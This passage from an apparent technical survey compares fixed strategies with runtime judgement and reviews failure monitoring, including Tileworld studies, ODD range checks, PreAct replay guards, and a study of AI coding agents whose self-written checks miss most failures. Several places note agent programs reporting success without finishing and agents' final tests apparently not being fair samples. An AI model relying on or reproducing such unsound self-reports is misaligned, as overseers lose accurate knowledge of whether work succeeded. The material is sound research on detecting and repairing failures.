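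The choice therefore depends heavily on e, which is negative when runtime judgement is more accurate on ordinary cases. If it is more accurate by 0.26 percentage points, then at $1 per failure the extra failures cancel the whole saving of $0.00258 per run, and fixing the strategy in advance is the worse choice even if conditions never break. Thirty test runs are too few to detect such a small difference. As García-Carrasco and colleagues note, 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate of 90%. Showing at 95% confidence that the workflow's error rate is below 0.26% would take about 1,160 runs without a failure. The conversation study suggests that the sign of e depends on which alternative the fixed strategy is compared with. The small insurance model failed less often than the orchestrated large model but scored lower on task success than the same large model with the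 whole flowchart.

The inequality overstates the value of runtime judgement in one respect, because it assumes that an agent copes with every break. If an agent fails a share q of the runs between a break and the point when the fixed strategy's failure would have been noticed, the left side becomes w + h((1 − q)DL + R). With D = 10 and the 1% advantage, a q of 0.255, as for GPT-5.5 on the altered Endless Terminals tasks, lowers the threshold from 800 runs to 600. Monitoring lowers D, but it also adds its running costs and the cost of stopping or asking for help after a false alarm to the left side.

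### How often to reconsider a plan

The same trade-off arises within a single task. An agent with a plan can finish it or stop partway to reconsider, but the world keeps changing while it thinks. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this trade-off in Tileworld, a grid on which an agent earns points by filling holes that appear and disappear. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. One would expect bold agents to do better when the world changes slowly, since plans seldom go out of date, and cautious agents to do better when it changes quickly.

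In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to watch their fuel and could earn more by matching the shapes of tiles and holes. The agents filtered out new options that conflicted with their plans unless they looked important enough to trigger an override. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination.

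The most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest, where the difference was not statistically significant. Its advantage grew as the world sped up, peaked and then shrank, but never became negative in the range tested. Pollack explains this pattern by two effects that both grow with the rate of change. A faster world offers more options and less time to think about them, so ignoring options helps more. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so each missed opportunity hurts more.

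In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge found that when planning took no time, the bold agent did better up to a rate of change of about 28, on a scale that ran to 80, and the cautious agent did better above that. When each plan took four time steps, the cautious agent lost the most, because it replanned before every move. Planning time probably explains much of the difference from Pollack's result, though the two versions of Tileworld also differ in other ways.

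Neither policy meets the standard that Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999) state in *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, where an optimal agent always deliberates when that will change its intentions and never when it will not. However, an agent usually has to deliberate to find out whether its intentions will change.

Their own simulation shows why. A robot has to collect potato crisps from rooms A and B and take them to a laboratory. On the way to A it finds the main door closed, and the only other route is through a cluttered corridor. A score for how well the current plan suits the situation falls sharply. The robot reconsiders and goes to B first, in case the door opens in the meantime. When it returns, the door is still closed and the score falls again, but there is nothing else to collect. The robot reconsiders and keeps its plan. The signal was the same both times, but by the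 rule the second deliberation was a waste.

Schut and Wooldridge replaced the rule with an estimate. Their adaptive agent compares the distance to the hole it is heading for with a guess at how close a new one might be, and deliberates if

distance to current hole > average distance / number of new holes expected since it last deliberated.

If the average distance to a square is 10 steps and the agent expects two new holes, it reconsiders its plan whenever its current hole is more than five steps away. When planning took no time, this agent beat both the bold and the cautious agents at every rate of change. When planning took a long time, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

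However, the adaptive agent needs to know how quickly holes appear, and Schut and Wooldridge gave it those statistics and kept them constant. Its rule for when to think is itself a fixed strategy, and if the world began changing at a different rate, the rule would be operating outside the conditions it was designed for.

### Inborn preferences and learning

Biologists ask a similar question about when an animal should be born with a preference and when it should learn one. The usual answer is that learning is better when the environment changes. *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) distinguishes two factors that this answer conflates: fixity, which is how consistently the same action is best, and reliability, which is how well an individual's experience indicates the best action.

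In the simplest case, there are two actions, choosing wrongly is equally harmful either way, and learning itself has no drawbacks. Let f be the chance that the inborn preference picks the better action, and r the chance that following experience does. Learning is better when r > f. Suppose f is 70%. If r is only 60%, the animal should follow its preference, even though the preference is wrong 30% of the time. If r is 90%, it should learn. If learning had drawbacks, r would have to exceed f by enough to make up for them.

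The experiment varied both quantities in populations of fruit flies over 30 generations. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) reports in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* that their combination determined whether the flies evolved to learn or not to learn. Another experiment, over 40 generations, varied how reliable smells and colours were for the flies. Flies from populations with reliable smells became better at learning about smells than about colours, and the reverse happened where colours were reliable.

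A decade later, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, still found few studies that had directly tested the evolution of learning. They also found that "change" often has different meanings in different models.

The distinction also applies to runtime judgement, which needs trustworthy evidence from the task at hand. An agent that believed the three zeros from the re-encoded log files did no better than a script. Frequent breaks are therefore a weaker argument for runtime judgement than they appear, because they make the fixed strategy worse, but an agent with misleading observations can still decide badly.

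### The broken leg

People who use formulas have long argued about when to overrule them. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl considered a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema on a given evening. Even if the formula has a good record, an observer who learns that the person has just broken a leg should drop its prediction. The formula does not account for broken legs, and it could hardly include every rare event that might keep a person at home, but anyone can see that a broken leg makes the trip unlikely.

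The broken-leg case is persuasive because the new fact is certain and its effect is obvious. Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed studies in which clinicians could see a formula's conclusion and depart from it. The clinicians found too many exceptions, and more of their changes were wrong than right. They would have done better to follow the formula every time, even if that meant missing an occasional real exception.

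Later studies of people at work mostly agree. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li examined 15 firms that had introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. New hires stayed about 15% longer once the test was in use. Managers could still choose a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one, but the more often a manager did so, the sooner their hires tended to leave. If the managers had mostly been acting on good private information, their exceptions should have improved the results.

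Some people can override an algorithm well even when most do it badly. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation when setting bail. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better. These judges appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to recent, striking events.

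That is close to Meehl's distinction, since a broken leg is relevant information that the formula lacks, while a vivid recent case may only feel like such information. But the studies of hiring and bail cover formulas in everyday use, mostly on the kinds of people they were built to assess. In the cost comparison, the studies are mainly evidence about e, the extra mistakes people make when they use judgement on ordinary cases. They provide much less evidence about how well the same managers and judges would do after a change that made the formula wrong.

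## Checks on the assumptions a strategy states

In the cost comparison, the number of failures before anyone notices mattered far more than the price of a run. The most direct way to reduce that number is to write down what the strategy relies on and test it at every step. For example, the log-counting program would have caught the switch to UTF-16 if it had one extra line that stopped it when a file contained null bytes. But its author would only write that line after realising that the encoding mattered. Range checks on an operating domain, guards in a replayed workflow and assertions inside a program are all limited in the same way, because they cover only what their authors thought to check.

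### Range checks on an operating domain

Much of an ODD consists of limits on quantities, which a few simple rules can check. Dario and colleagues built an ODD monitor for the runway detector, assuming that GPS and similar sensors supply the aircraft's position and attitude. The monitor rejects an image if the aircraft is outside the approach cone, for example if it is rolling by more than 10 degrees or is more than 4 degrees off to one side. Engineers can verify and certify rules like these.

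On its own, this monitor missed 77% of the network's errors and rejected 20% of the images the network got right. Most of the errors occurred inside the cone, where every value is within its limits.

The written ODD also requires a clear day, but the monitor does not check the weather because the images came without weather records. When Dario and colleagues added fog to the test images, the network's error rate rose from 20% to between 24% and 29%, depending on how thick the fog was. The fog did not change the recorded positions, so the ODD monitor would have raised the same alarms as before.

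*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats measurement and comparison as separate claims that a safety case has to support. Its example is an automated truck driving between depots. The truck must classify each condition correctly and then compare the result with what its operational design domain (ODD) permits. If it mistakes heavy snow for light snow, it will keep driving even if it makes the comparison correctly. The paper suggests tracking how often the truck fails to detect snowfall.

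An undetected exit may have no immediate effect. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a vehicle that can still drive outside its ODD but can no longer bring itself to a safe state. If a fault then occurs, whether the vehicle stops safely may depend on luck.

The rules can check only the written operational design domain (ODD), so even perfect sensing would not remove the limit. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) states that an ODD can only approximate the real conditions. A learned detector might cover some of what the rules leave out, but the paper excludes neural detectors from its method because they would need training, safety assurance and an ODD of their own.

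### Guards in a replayed workflow

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a phone or computer through its screen. After an agent completes a task, PreAct compiles the run into a state machine. Each state holds a pattern that the screen must match, and each transition holds an action, such as a tap. On later runs, PreAct checks the pattern before it acts. While the patterns match, it calls no language model, so a replay on the web benchmark took an eighth to a thirteenth of the agent's time. If a pattern doesn't match or an action fails, the replay stops and the full agent continues from the current screen.

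What a check can detect depends on the pattern it looks for, as the published program for adding a contact shows. The program looks for the first-name field before typing the first name, the last-name field after typing the first name, and the phone field after typing the last name. These patterns confirm that the form is open and ready for the next step, but not that the text was entered, because the last-name field is probably on the screen either way. The final state, "contact saved", has no screen pattern.

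Li logged five programs that ran to their last step and reported success without completing the task. One filled in the contact form and pressed Save, but a stale field had left the name blank, and the phone stored no contact.

To keep such programs out, PreAct reruns each new program from a clean start and stores it only if the benchmark's own scorer confirms the result. On 15 Android tasks, the system with this test solved an average of 1.2 more tasks in the second round than in the first, and 1.4 fewer without it. On six desktop tasks, it solved 0.2 more with the test and 2.4 fewer without it. But an ordinary phone has no scorer, and, as Li acknowledges, rerunning a program to test it could send the same payment twice. The test also runs before the program is stored, so it cannot detect a later change.

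The guards that run during a replay made less difference. Removing them reduced the number of completed tasks by an average of 0.67 out of 15 in three paired comparisons, which could be due to chance (p = 0.125). Li attributes the small effect to short tasks in which the screen rarely differs from the expected one. The experiment is therefore a weak test of how the guards would perform after a real change.

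### Assertions inside a program

An assertion is a condition that must be true when a program reaches a certain point. García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled workflows whose closed lists of answers work as assertions. These lists catch an invented music genre but not the wrong genre from the list. García-Carrasco and colleagues also describe FlashScript, a compiler that saves some of a program's model calls by storing values from a recorded run behind guards.

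An author who overlooks a condition when writing a strategy may well overlook it again when writing the assertions. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) measured how much the assertions miss when an AI agent writes both them and the strategy. Each agent wrote a program for a task, ran it, studied its failures and revised it. The researchers then froze the program and changed its environment.

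Three of the five tasks are games: Seaquest, an arcade game in which a submarine rescues divers; Kangaroo, a platform game; and Craftax, an open-ended survival game. In the fourth task, service autoscaling, the program adds and removes servers to keep a simulated service within its targets. In the fifth, AppWorld, it compiles a daily report from several apps, and a day counts as a success only if the whole report is correct.

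Up to seven models wrote programs for each task. The main results come from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the others from Claude Code and five open models. The Codex programs performed well before the changes. For example, the autoscaling programs met the service target in about 15 of 16 hours, up from 0.7 before the rounds of improvement.

Some program formats required the agent to list the assumptions behind its rules, each with a check that ran at every step. A check could confirm its assumption, contradict it or give no verdict. Outside AppWorld, where a single contradiction was enough, an assumption counted as broken and raised an alarm once

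c ≥ 3 and c > k,

where c is the number of contradictions so far in the episode and k is the number of confirmations. The instructions asked for assumptions about what actions cost and achieve, how fast things move and what stays unaffected. They also warned that an assumption is useless if a changed game never contradicts it. However, only the task score determined which version of a program survived, so nothing rewarded an agent for writing better checks.

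Separate agent sessions wrote most of the changes without seeing the programs or their results, but the researchers wrote nine of the 25 Seaquest changes used to test detection. In one autoscaling change, new servers took fifteen minutes to start instead of three. In one AppWorld change, a payment app swapped the sender and receiver in its transaction lists. A change stayed in the study only if the task was still possible.

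Each program ran for ten episodes under each change and counted as failing if

J_changed < ½ J_original,

where J is its average task score. A detector missed the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of the ten episodes. The miss rates are therefore shares of failing pairs of program and change, rather than shares of single runs.

### How much the agents' own checks missed

The Codex programs' own checks missed 52% of 168 failures in Seaquest, 55% of 22 in Kangaroo, 64% of 25 in service autoscaling and 89% of 28 in AppWorld. They missed none of the eight failures in Craftax. The checks in programs by the six other models missed 65% of failures in autoscaling, and those in programs by three open models missed 82% in AppWorld.

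The Craftax checks also raised unnecessary alarms in 32% of the cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked. The Seaquest checks had many misses, and they also raised false alarms in 21% of the episodes where nothing had changed.

Changing the threshold does not solve this. Cao and colleagues recomputed the Seaquest alarms for a range of thresholds. When contradictions had to outnumber confirmations, the checks still missed about half or more of the failures. Dropping that requirement and raising an alarm after one contradiction cut the misses to 11%, but it also raised alarms in 79% of unchanged episodes. Contradictions were also common in normal play, so counting them could not distinguish it from failure.

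In Seaquest, the checks missed 39% of the failures under the researchers' own changes but 59% under those written by the separate sessions. An evaluation could therefore overstate how well a detector works if the people who build it also choose the changes.

The figures are uncertain, partly because a few changes caused most of the failures. In Seaquest, five of the 25 changes accounted for 187 of the 295 failures, counting programs without checks. Cao and colleagues also acknowledge that few independent programs outside Seaquest had checks. When they pooled all the standard programs and allowed for the small number of changes, the 95% interval for the miss rate was entirely above one half only in AppWorld, where its lower end was 73%, compared with 44% in autoscaling, 40% in Seaquest and 8% in Kangaroo.

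The AppWorld result also needed a second test because the researchers chose its criterion for failure after seeing that the two they had fixed in advance produced too few failures. They then registered this third criterion and had Codex write 16 new programs, whose checks missed 95% of 112 failures.

### A check that never applies

One Codex program for Seaquest has a rule for collecting divers that relies on three assumptions, about steering, the oxygen that actions use, and picking up divers. The pickup assumption reads "Overlapping a visible diver adds one carried diver while below capacity." Its check applies only when the submarine overlaps the diver it is chasing, and tests whether the number of divers on board has gone up.

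Under one change, a diver turns and swims away when the submarine comes within 40 pixels in the same lane. The program keeps chasing divers but never reaches one, so the pickup check never produces a result. Steering, firing and oxygen work as before, and the other assumptions still hold. Rescues fall from 3.6 per episode to zero, and no check raises an alarm in any of the ten episodes.

The check is correct. It tests the statement "if the submarine reaches a diver, the diver comes aboard", and nothing can contradict that statement until the submarine reaches a diver. The strategy also assumed, without stating it, that chasing a diver leads to reaching it, and that assumption failed.

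The records of the run still contained clear evidence. By step 1,500 of the first episode, the number of divers on board was changing at a rate outside its normal range. The pickup check had also stopped producing confirmations.

Cao and colleagues used this by learning from 20 normal episodes how often each Seaquest check is confirmed and contradicted. An alarm based on unusual numbers of contradictions missed 61% of the failures. An alarm that also used unusual numbers of confirmations missed 15%, and it went off in about 4% of unchanged episodes. They had chosen these settings on the same data. With the settings held fixed, the alarm missed 11% to 20% of the failures of other Codex programs in Seaquest, Kangaroo and autoscaling, but 48% of the failures for the six other models in autoscaling.

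A standard bound explains why the extra count can help so much. For any monitor,

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(P₁, P₀).

Here the detection rate is one minus the miss rate, P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the monitor's data in healthy and failing runs, and TV is the total variation distance between them. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose a monitor records only contradictions, and the diver check produces none before or after the change. The distance is then 0, so the monitor's detection rate for this failure cannot exceed its false alarm rate, whatever alarm rule it uses. If it also records the confirmations, which disappear when the divers start to flee, the distance could be close to 1.

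### Adding more relations

To test whether coverage was the main problem, Cao and colleagues kept the programs fixed and added relations to the programs' checks. A relation is one statistic of one recorded variable, such as how often the number of divers on board changes. They called a relation informative if it often raised an alarm when other programs were run under the same change, and unrelated if it almost never did. They also tried relations drawn at random. The table shows the percentage of failures missed.

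| Task | Own checks | With informative relations | With as many unrelated relations | With 32 random relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 52 | 4 | 50 | 4 |
| Service autoscaling, seven models | 65 | 4 | 63 | 4 |
| Kangaroo | 48 | 20 | 48 | 15 |

Choosing informative relations requires knowing the change in advance, which no one does in deployment. Random relations need no such knowledge, so their results are more surprising. In Seaquest, 51% of the failures went undetected with one random relation, 25% with eight, 14% with 16 and 4% with 32. This is roughly what would happen if each relation had an 8% chance of catching any given failure that the checks had missed. A change that halves a program's score probably disturbs many variables at once, so a monitor does not have to track any particular one.

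The random relations still relied on prior knowledge, however. They came from a list of statistics that Cao and colleagues had already designed for another monitor, and each needed a normal range learned from earlier runs. Cao and colleagues point out that the experiment shows the records contain the signal but doesn't show that an agent would find it.

Agents did badly when asked directly for wide coverage. Cao and colleagues told the Codex agents that wrote the Seaquest programs to write monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number. These monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged episodes. Telling the agents to keep only ranges that also held in separate normal episodes lowered the rate only to 99.6%. Yet every agent's final test, usually six episodes, had raised no alarm. A monitor that gives false alarms at least 90% of the time would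 pass six fair tests at most once in a million attempts, so those episodes were almost certainly not a fair sample.

### Telling the author what the checks are for

The standard Seaquest instructions did not mention deployment. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that the program would run alone in a game that might change, and that its author could be brought back to repair it only if an assumption broke. They also warned that an alarm in an unchanged game would waste a call. They added a similar paragraph to the AppWorld instructions, which already said that nobody would check the report and that a failed check would raise an alarm.

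| Author and task | Failures missed, standard → informed | Unchanged runs with an alarm, standard → informed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Seaquest | 69% → 6% | 6% → 10% |
| Codex, AppWorld | 95% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AppWorld | 94% → 84% | 0% → 0% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5, AppWorld | 51% → 87% | 50% → 13% |
| gemma-4-31B, AppWorld | 86% → 100% | 14% → 0% |

The researchers had predicted that Codex's checks would still miss at least 30% of the failures in Seaquest and half in AppWorld, so the size of the improvement surprised them.

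In Seaquest, all 16 informed programs included a check that the mission was making progress, and none of the 16 standard programs did. One such check required a full delivery of divers within a set number of oxygen refills. Without these checks, the informed programs would have missed 70% of their failures, about the same as the standard ones. The informed programs detected more of their failures because Codex had added a deadline for results, which works whatever the cause of the failure, and not because it had become better at identifying what its rules relied on.

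An AppWorld program cannot observe whether its report is correct, so a deadline would not help. Instead, the informed Codex programs obtained the same information in different ways and compared the results. For example, they checked that a filtered query returned the same records as fetching the full list and filtering it. These programs were about three times as long as the standard ones. They produced correct reports on 96% of unchanged days, while the standard programs did so on 100%.

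The open models gained little or nothing. Mistral's standard programs seem better than its informed ones only because half of the standard programs raised an alarm every day, and so caught every failure. The other half must have missed nearly everything. Gemma's lower miss rate under the standard instructions probably has a similar explanation.

Cao and colleagues tried the added paragraph only in Seaquest and AppWorld. They did not test having agents also choose between versions of a program by how well the checks detect failures.

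### Watching the outcome

Cao and colleagues' outcome rule is much simpler and ignores the program's assumptions. It raises an alarm if an episode has fewer than half as many successes, such as rescues, as the program averaged over 20 normal episodes. This is almost the study's definition of failure, so the rule predictably catches most failures. But it also shows that the agents could have done better than they did by writing a very simple check.

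The study's general monitor has no rules about any particular task. It uses 20 episodes to learn normal ranges for measures such as how often each kind of object moves or disappears, and keeps only those ranges that also hold in separate normal episodes. Where the program can observe its successes, the monitor also learns a minimum for them. The table compares both detectors with the Codex programs' own checks and gives needless alarms as a percentage of the changed cases in which the program still worked.

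| Task | Failures missed (%): own checks / outcome rule / general monitor | Needless alarms (%): own checks / outcome rule / general monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 52 / 7 / 5 | 23 / 11 / 69 |
| Kangaroo | 55 / 9 / 18 | 8 / 0 / 58 |
| Service autoscaling | 64 / 8 / 0 | 13 / 0 / 52 |
| AppWorld | 89 / not available / 61 | 0 / not available / 40 |
| Craftax | 0 / 25 / 0 | 32 / 7 / 100 |

The general monitor caught most failures in Seaquest, Kangaroo and autoscaling, and raised alarms in at most 3% of unchanged episodes. But in those tasks it also raised alarms for 52% to 69% of the programs that still worked after a change. It mostly detects change, harmful or not. In Seaquest, 36% of the changed cases in which it raised an alarm were failures, compared with 82% for the outcome rule.

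Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the general monitor, because the programs' own checks had no normal runs to refer to. They also developed the monitor on Seaquest. In Craftax it raised alarms on 68% of unchanged days, which makes it useless there. In AppWorld it missed 61% of the failures because it did not record the formats and nested data that had changed.

Agents did better when they wrote a monitor as a separate job. When asked to write monitors for the finished Seaquest programs, Codex produced ones that missed 25% of the failures. They raised needless alarms in 8% of the cases where the program still worked, and false alarms in about 1% of unchanged episodes. Codex could also recognise failures afterwards from unlabelled recordings. It identified a change in all 120 episodes from failing Seaquest programs and in none of the 80 unchanged ones. Codex could therefore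 detect the failures, but had not used that ability when writing the original checks.

### Repairs and the cost of a late call

A missed failure matters more if someone could have repaired it. Cao and colleagues called back the agent that had written each failing program, whether or not an alarm had sounded, without telling it what had changed. The agent could run the program in the changed environment and revise it. They counted a repair as successful if the new version reached at least half of the original score.

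Codex repaired 69 of the 77 failures that raised no alarm in Seaquest, all 37 in autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld. These totals include programs that had no checks. The repaired Seaquest programs averaged 81% of their original performance, up from 5% before the repair. Whether Codex received a report from the monitor, a bare alert or no information made no clear difference, probably because it could see the program fail for itself.

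The Seaquest figures leave out one change, in which sharks eat the divers, because no program completed a rescue under it. Counting it as 40 failures that no one could repair would lower the share of all failures that were both missed and repaired from 64% to 47%.

Weaker models were less successful. In autoscaling, the share of failures that the checks missed and the agent then repaired was 65% for Qwen3.8-27B but only about 10% for Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B. In AppWorld, repairs by these three models often solved the new problem but made the program worse at the old task. Between a fifth and a quarter of their repair sessions produced a program that scored less than half as much as before in the original environment, compared with one of Codex's 58 sessions.

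To measure the cost of missing a failure, the researchers replayed ten-day deployments from their recordings. The environment changed just before day 4. The first alarm opened a repair session at the end of that day, and no deployment could have more than one session. They measured

V = task success over the ten days ÷ success of the original program with no change.

A program that failed completely from day 4 would score 0.30. A perfect repair at the end of that day would raise its score to 0.90. The table covers failing programs by Codex that had their own checks.

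| What called the agent | Seaquest | Service autoscaling | AppWorld, standard | AppWorld, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| General monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the standard checks in place, replacing Codex with a perfect repairer raised the value by only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in autoscaling, while replacing the checks with the general monitor raised it by 0.35 and 0.28.

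Part of the Seaquest difference comes from the limit of one session. In 24 of 61 failing deployments, a false alarm used up the session before anything had changed. If early alarms don't use up the session, the value with the program's own checks rises to 0.60 and the general monitor's advantage falls to 0.21. Cao and colleagues list the single call and the use of recorded sessions among the study's limits, since a real deployment could call its author several times.

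The general monitor's needless alarms also reduce its value. Across all 48 changed autoscaling deployments, including those where the program still worked, it opened a session in 83%, while the programs' own checks did so in 42%. If each session is counted as a loss of one day of full performance, the net value is 0.81 with the general monitor and 0.70 with the checks. The general monitor remains the better choice until the loss per session reaches 3.7 days. For programs that still worked, its sessions caused a small net loss even at one day per session.

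A language model was a poor substitute for either. The researchers gave GLM-5.2 daily summaries of the autoscaling service and asked whether the service had changed. In 57% of the failing Codex deployments, the model reported a change before one had happened. The resulting value was 0.55, compared with 0.83 for the general monitor on the same deployments.

For a timely alarm to help, the agent must also be able to act on it. For the autoscaling programs written by Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, the general monitor raised the value from 0.38 to only 0.46 and 0.47, because most of their repairs failed. A perfect repairer would have added more than 0.4 to both.

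## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and dynamics

Unlike range checks and assertions, some monitors don't need a list of assumptions. They compare each new input with the data the strategy was based on and raise an alarm if the input is too unfamiliar. This requires a score that should rise as inputs become less familiar, and a threshold for raising the alarm. Engineers usually set the threshold using only normal data, such as at the value that 99% of normal inputs stay below, because they have no examples of future failures. Most of the research is about the score.

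### Scoring a single input

The easiest score to obtain is the model's own confidence, which needs no extra training. A classifier usually gives each possible answer a probability, and the monitor raises an alarm if the highest one is low. But the probabilities have to add up to one across the answers the model was trained to give, so a classifier of cats and dogs can label a frog a cat with a probability close to one. Neural networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Sena Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) warns against using their unadjusted output scores to detect failures. Some policies, such as a controller that outputs a steering angle, may not give a probability at all.

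Distance scores measure how far an input lies from the training data, usually after a network has turned it into a list of features. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how the features vary together:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

where μ is the mean of the training data and Σ is their covariance matrix. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, this becomes

d² = (x₁² + x₂² − 2ρx₁x₂) / (1 − ρ²).

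Suppose ρ is 0.9. For the point (1.5, 1.5), d² is (4.5 − 4.05)/0.19, or 2.4, so the distance is 1.5. For (1.5, −1.5), d² is (4.5 + 4.05)/0.19, or 45, so the distance is 6.7. Each value is ordinary on its own, since about 13% of normal values lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so both points would pass a range check on each feature. But if the data are Gaussian, 31% of normal inputs lie farther out than the first point, and only about one in six billion lies farther out than the second.

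The method needs enough data to estimate Σ, and it assumes that normal inputs form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If they form two separate clumps, a point in the empty space between them is close to the mean and gets a low score. Kernel density estimation avoids that assumption by adding up a small bump of probability around each training point, but it works poorly with many features. Any distance computed from a network's features will also miss changes that those features don't capture.

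An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. Engineers train it only on normal data and use the rebuilding error to score how unfamiliar an input is. This assumes that the network will rebuild strange inputs badly, but a flexible autoencoder may rebuild them well.

Ensemble disagreement requires several models, each trained on a different sample of the same data. The models should agree where the data constrain them and may diverge elsewhere, so the variance of their outputs is used to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Training several models multiplies the compute required, and the method fails when all the models make the same mistake.

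Random network distillation uses two small networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to copy its outputs on the training data. The score is

‖g_θ(x) − h(x)‖²,

where h is the fixed random network and g_θ is the copy. The outputs of h mean nothing in themselves, and g_θ has no reason to match them on inputs unlike those it trained on. The method needs no labels. Because h always gives the same output for the same input, a large error cannot come from noise in the target, as it can when a network tries to predict what will happen next.

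The score stops working if g_θ copies h too well. If both networks were linear and the training inputs varied in every direction, g_θ would match h everywhere, and every input would score zero, however unfamiliar. Real networks are not linear, but how quickly the error grows away from the training data depends on their size and training, and an engineer needs some unfamiliar inputs to check that it grows fast enough. FIPER, a method for predicting robot failures, uses this kind of score.

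### When the policy acts

A policy's actions, unlike an image classifier's answers, help determine its next input. If a change pushes a robot slightly off its usual path, the next action starts from a less familiar position, and the deviation can grow. By the time the monitor raises an alarm, much of the unfamiliarity it detects may result from the policy's own response to the change.

The change may also be undetectable in any single observation. Suppose the two features in the example are an engine command and the acceleration that follows. At (1.5, 1.5) a strong push produces a strong acceleration, but at (1.5, −1.5) the same push slows the craft down. The command and the acceleration are each normal on their own, but the pairing is wrong. A detector for a policy therefore has to examine transitions, meaning the state, the action and the next state together.

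Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight detectors on one frozen policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. The policy receives eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and chooses among four engine commands. The researchers fitted each detector to 30 normal flights, then recorded 20 flights for each of nine faults, with the fault starting at step 166 of 500. They added five of the faults to recordings of finished flights and introduced the other four during flight, so the policy had to respond to those four.

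Their main measure is the AUROC, which here is the chance that a score from after the fault is higher than a score from the same part of a normal flight. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Comparing the same part of the flight matters because a score can rise during a flight even without a fault. One detector, which measures how quickly similar flights diverge, averaged 0.90 when later steps were compared with earlier ones, but it also reached 0.81 on flights with no fault. When its scores were compared with those from the same steps of normal flights, its AUROC was only 0.54.

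In the table, "window statistics" summarises the most recent readings with measures such as their mean, variance and slope. "Density" is kernel density estimation. "Dynamics model" is PEDM, an ensemble of networks that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Its score is the smallest error among many sampled predictions, so it is high only if none of them came close. The last column gives the share of normal steps that would raise an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the steps after the fault.

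| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Readings dropping to zero | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0 | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 0 | 1% |
| Stuck engine command | Density | 0.919 | 45 | 51% |
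| Larger movements | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 297 | 17% |
| Gradually larger movements | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 326 | 49% |
| Delayed readings | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 323 | 85% |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 334 | 88% |

Corrupted readings were easy to detect, much easier than changes in how the craft moved. The dynamics model had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but was the slowest to raise an alarm, taking 272 of a possible 334 steps on average. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score on held-out normal data, and most scores after a fault stayed below that. Window statistics had a similar AUROC, 0.839, and took 49 steps to raise an alarm. The plain Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.649.

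A short detection delay doesn't always mean that a method works. With delayed readings, window statistics raised the first alarm after 73 steps, but their AUROC was 0.533, so that alarm was probably luck. Larger faults were easier to detect. The dynamics model's AUROC was 0.61 when each movement was 15% larger than normal, and it reached 0.93 only when movements were 2.2 times their normal size.

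The two hardest rows are hard partly because of how the test was designed. In the last row, every step after the fault begins counts as abnormal, even when the main engine is off and nothing has changed. If the engine fired on 30% of steps, a perfect detector of altered movements would score only about 0.65. The delayed readings existed only in the recording, so the policy never acted on them. A real lander steering by old readings would probably drift, which might be easier to detect.

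Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, argue that two statistics are enough for detection. For each number in the observation, their detector takes the last ten values and computes their mean and a measure of how similar the latest value is to the others. An isolation forest then scores these statistics by how easily random splits separate them from the rest of the data. The simulated control tasks were balancing a pole (Cartpole), reaching for a target with an arm (Reacher) and pushing an object (Pusher). They trained the detector on 45 runs and tested it on 100. Training took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for the dynamics model and 20 minutes for DEXTER, a detector that uses 794 statistics per window.

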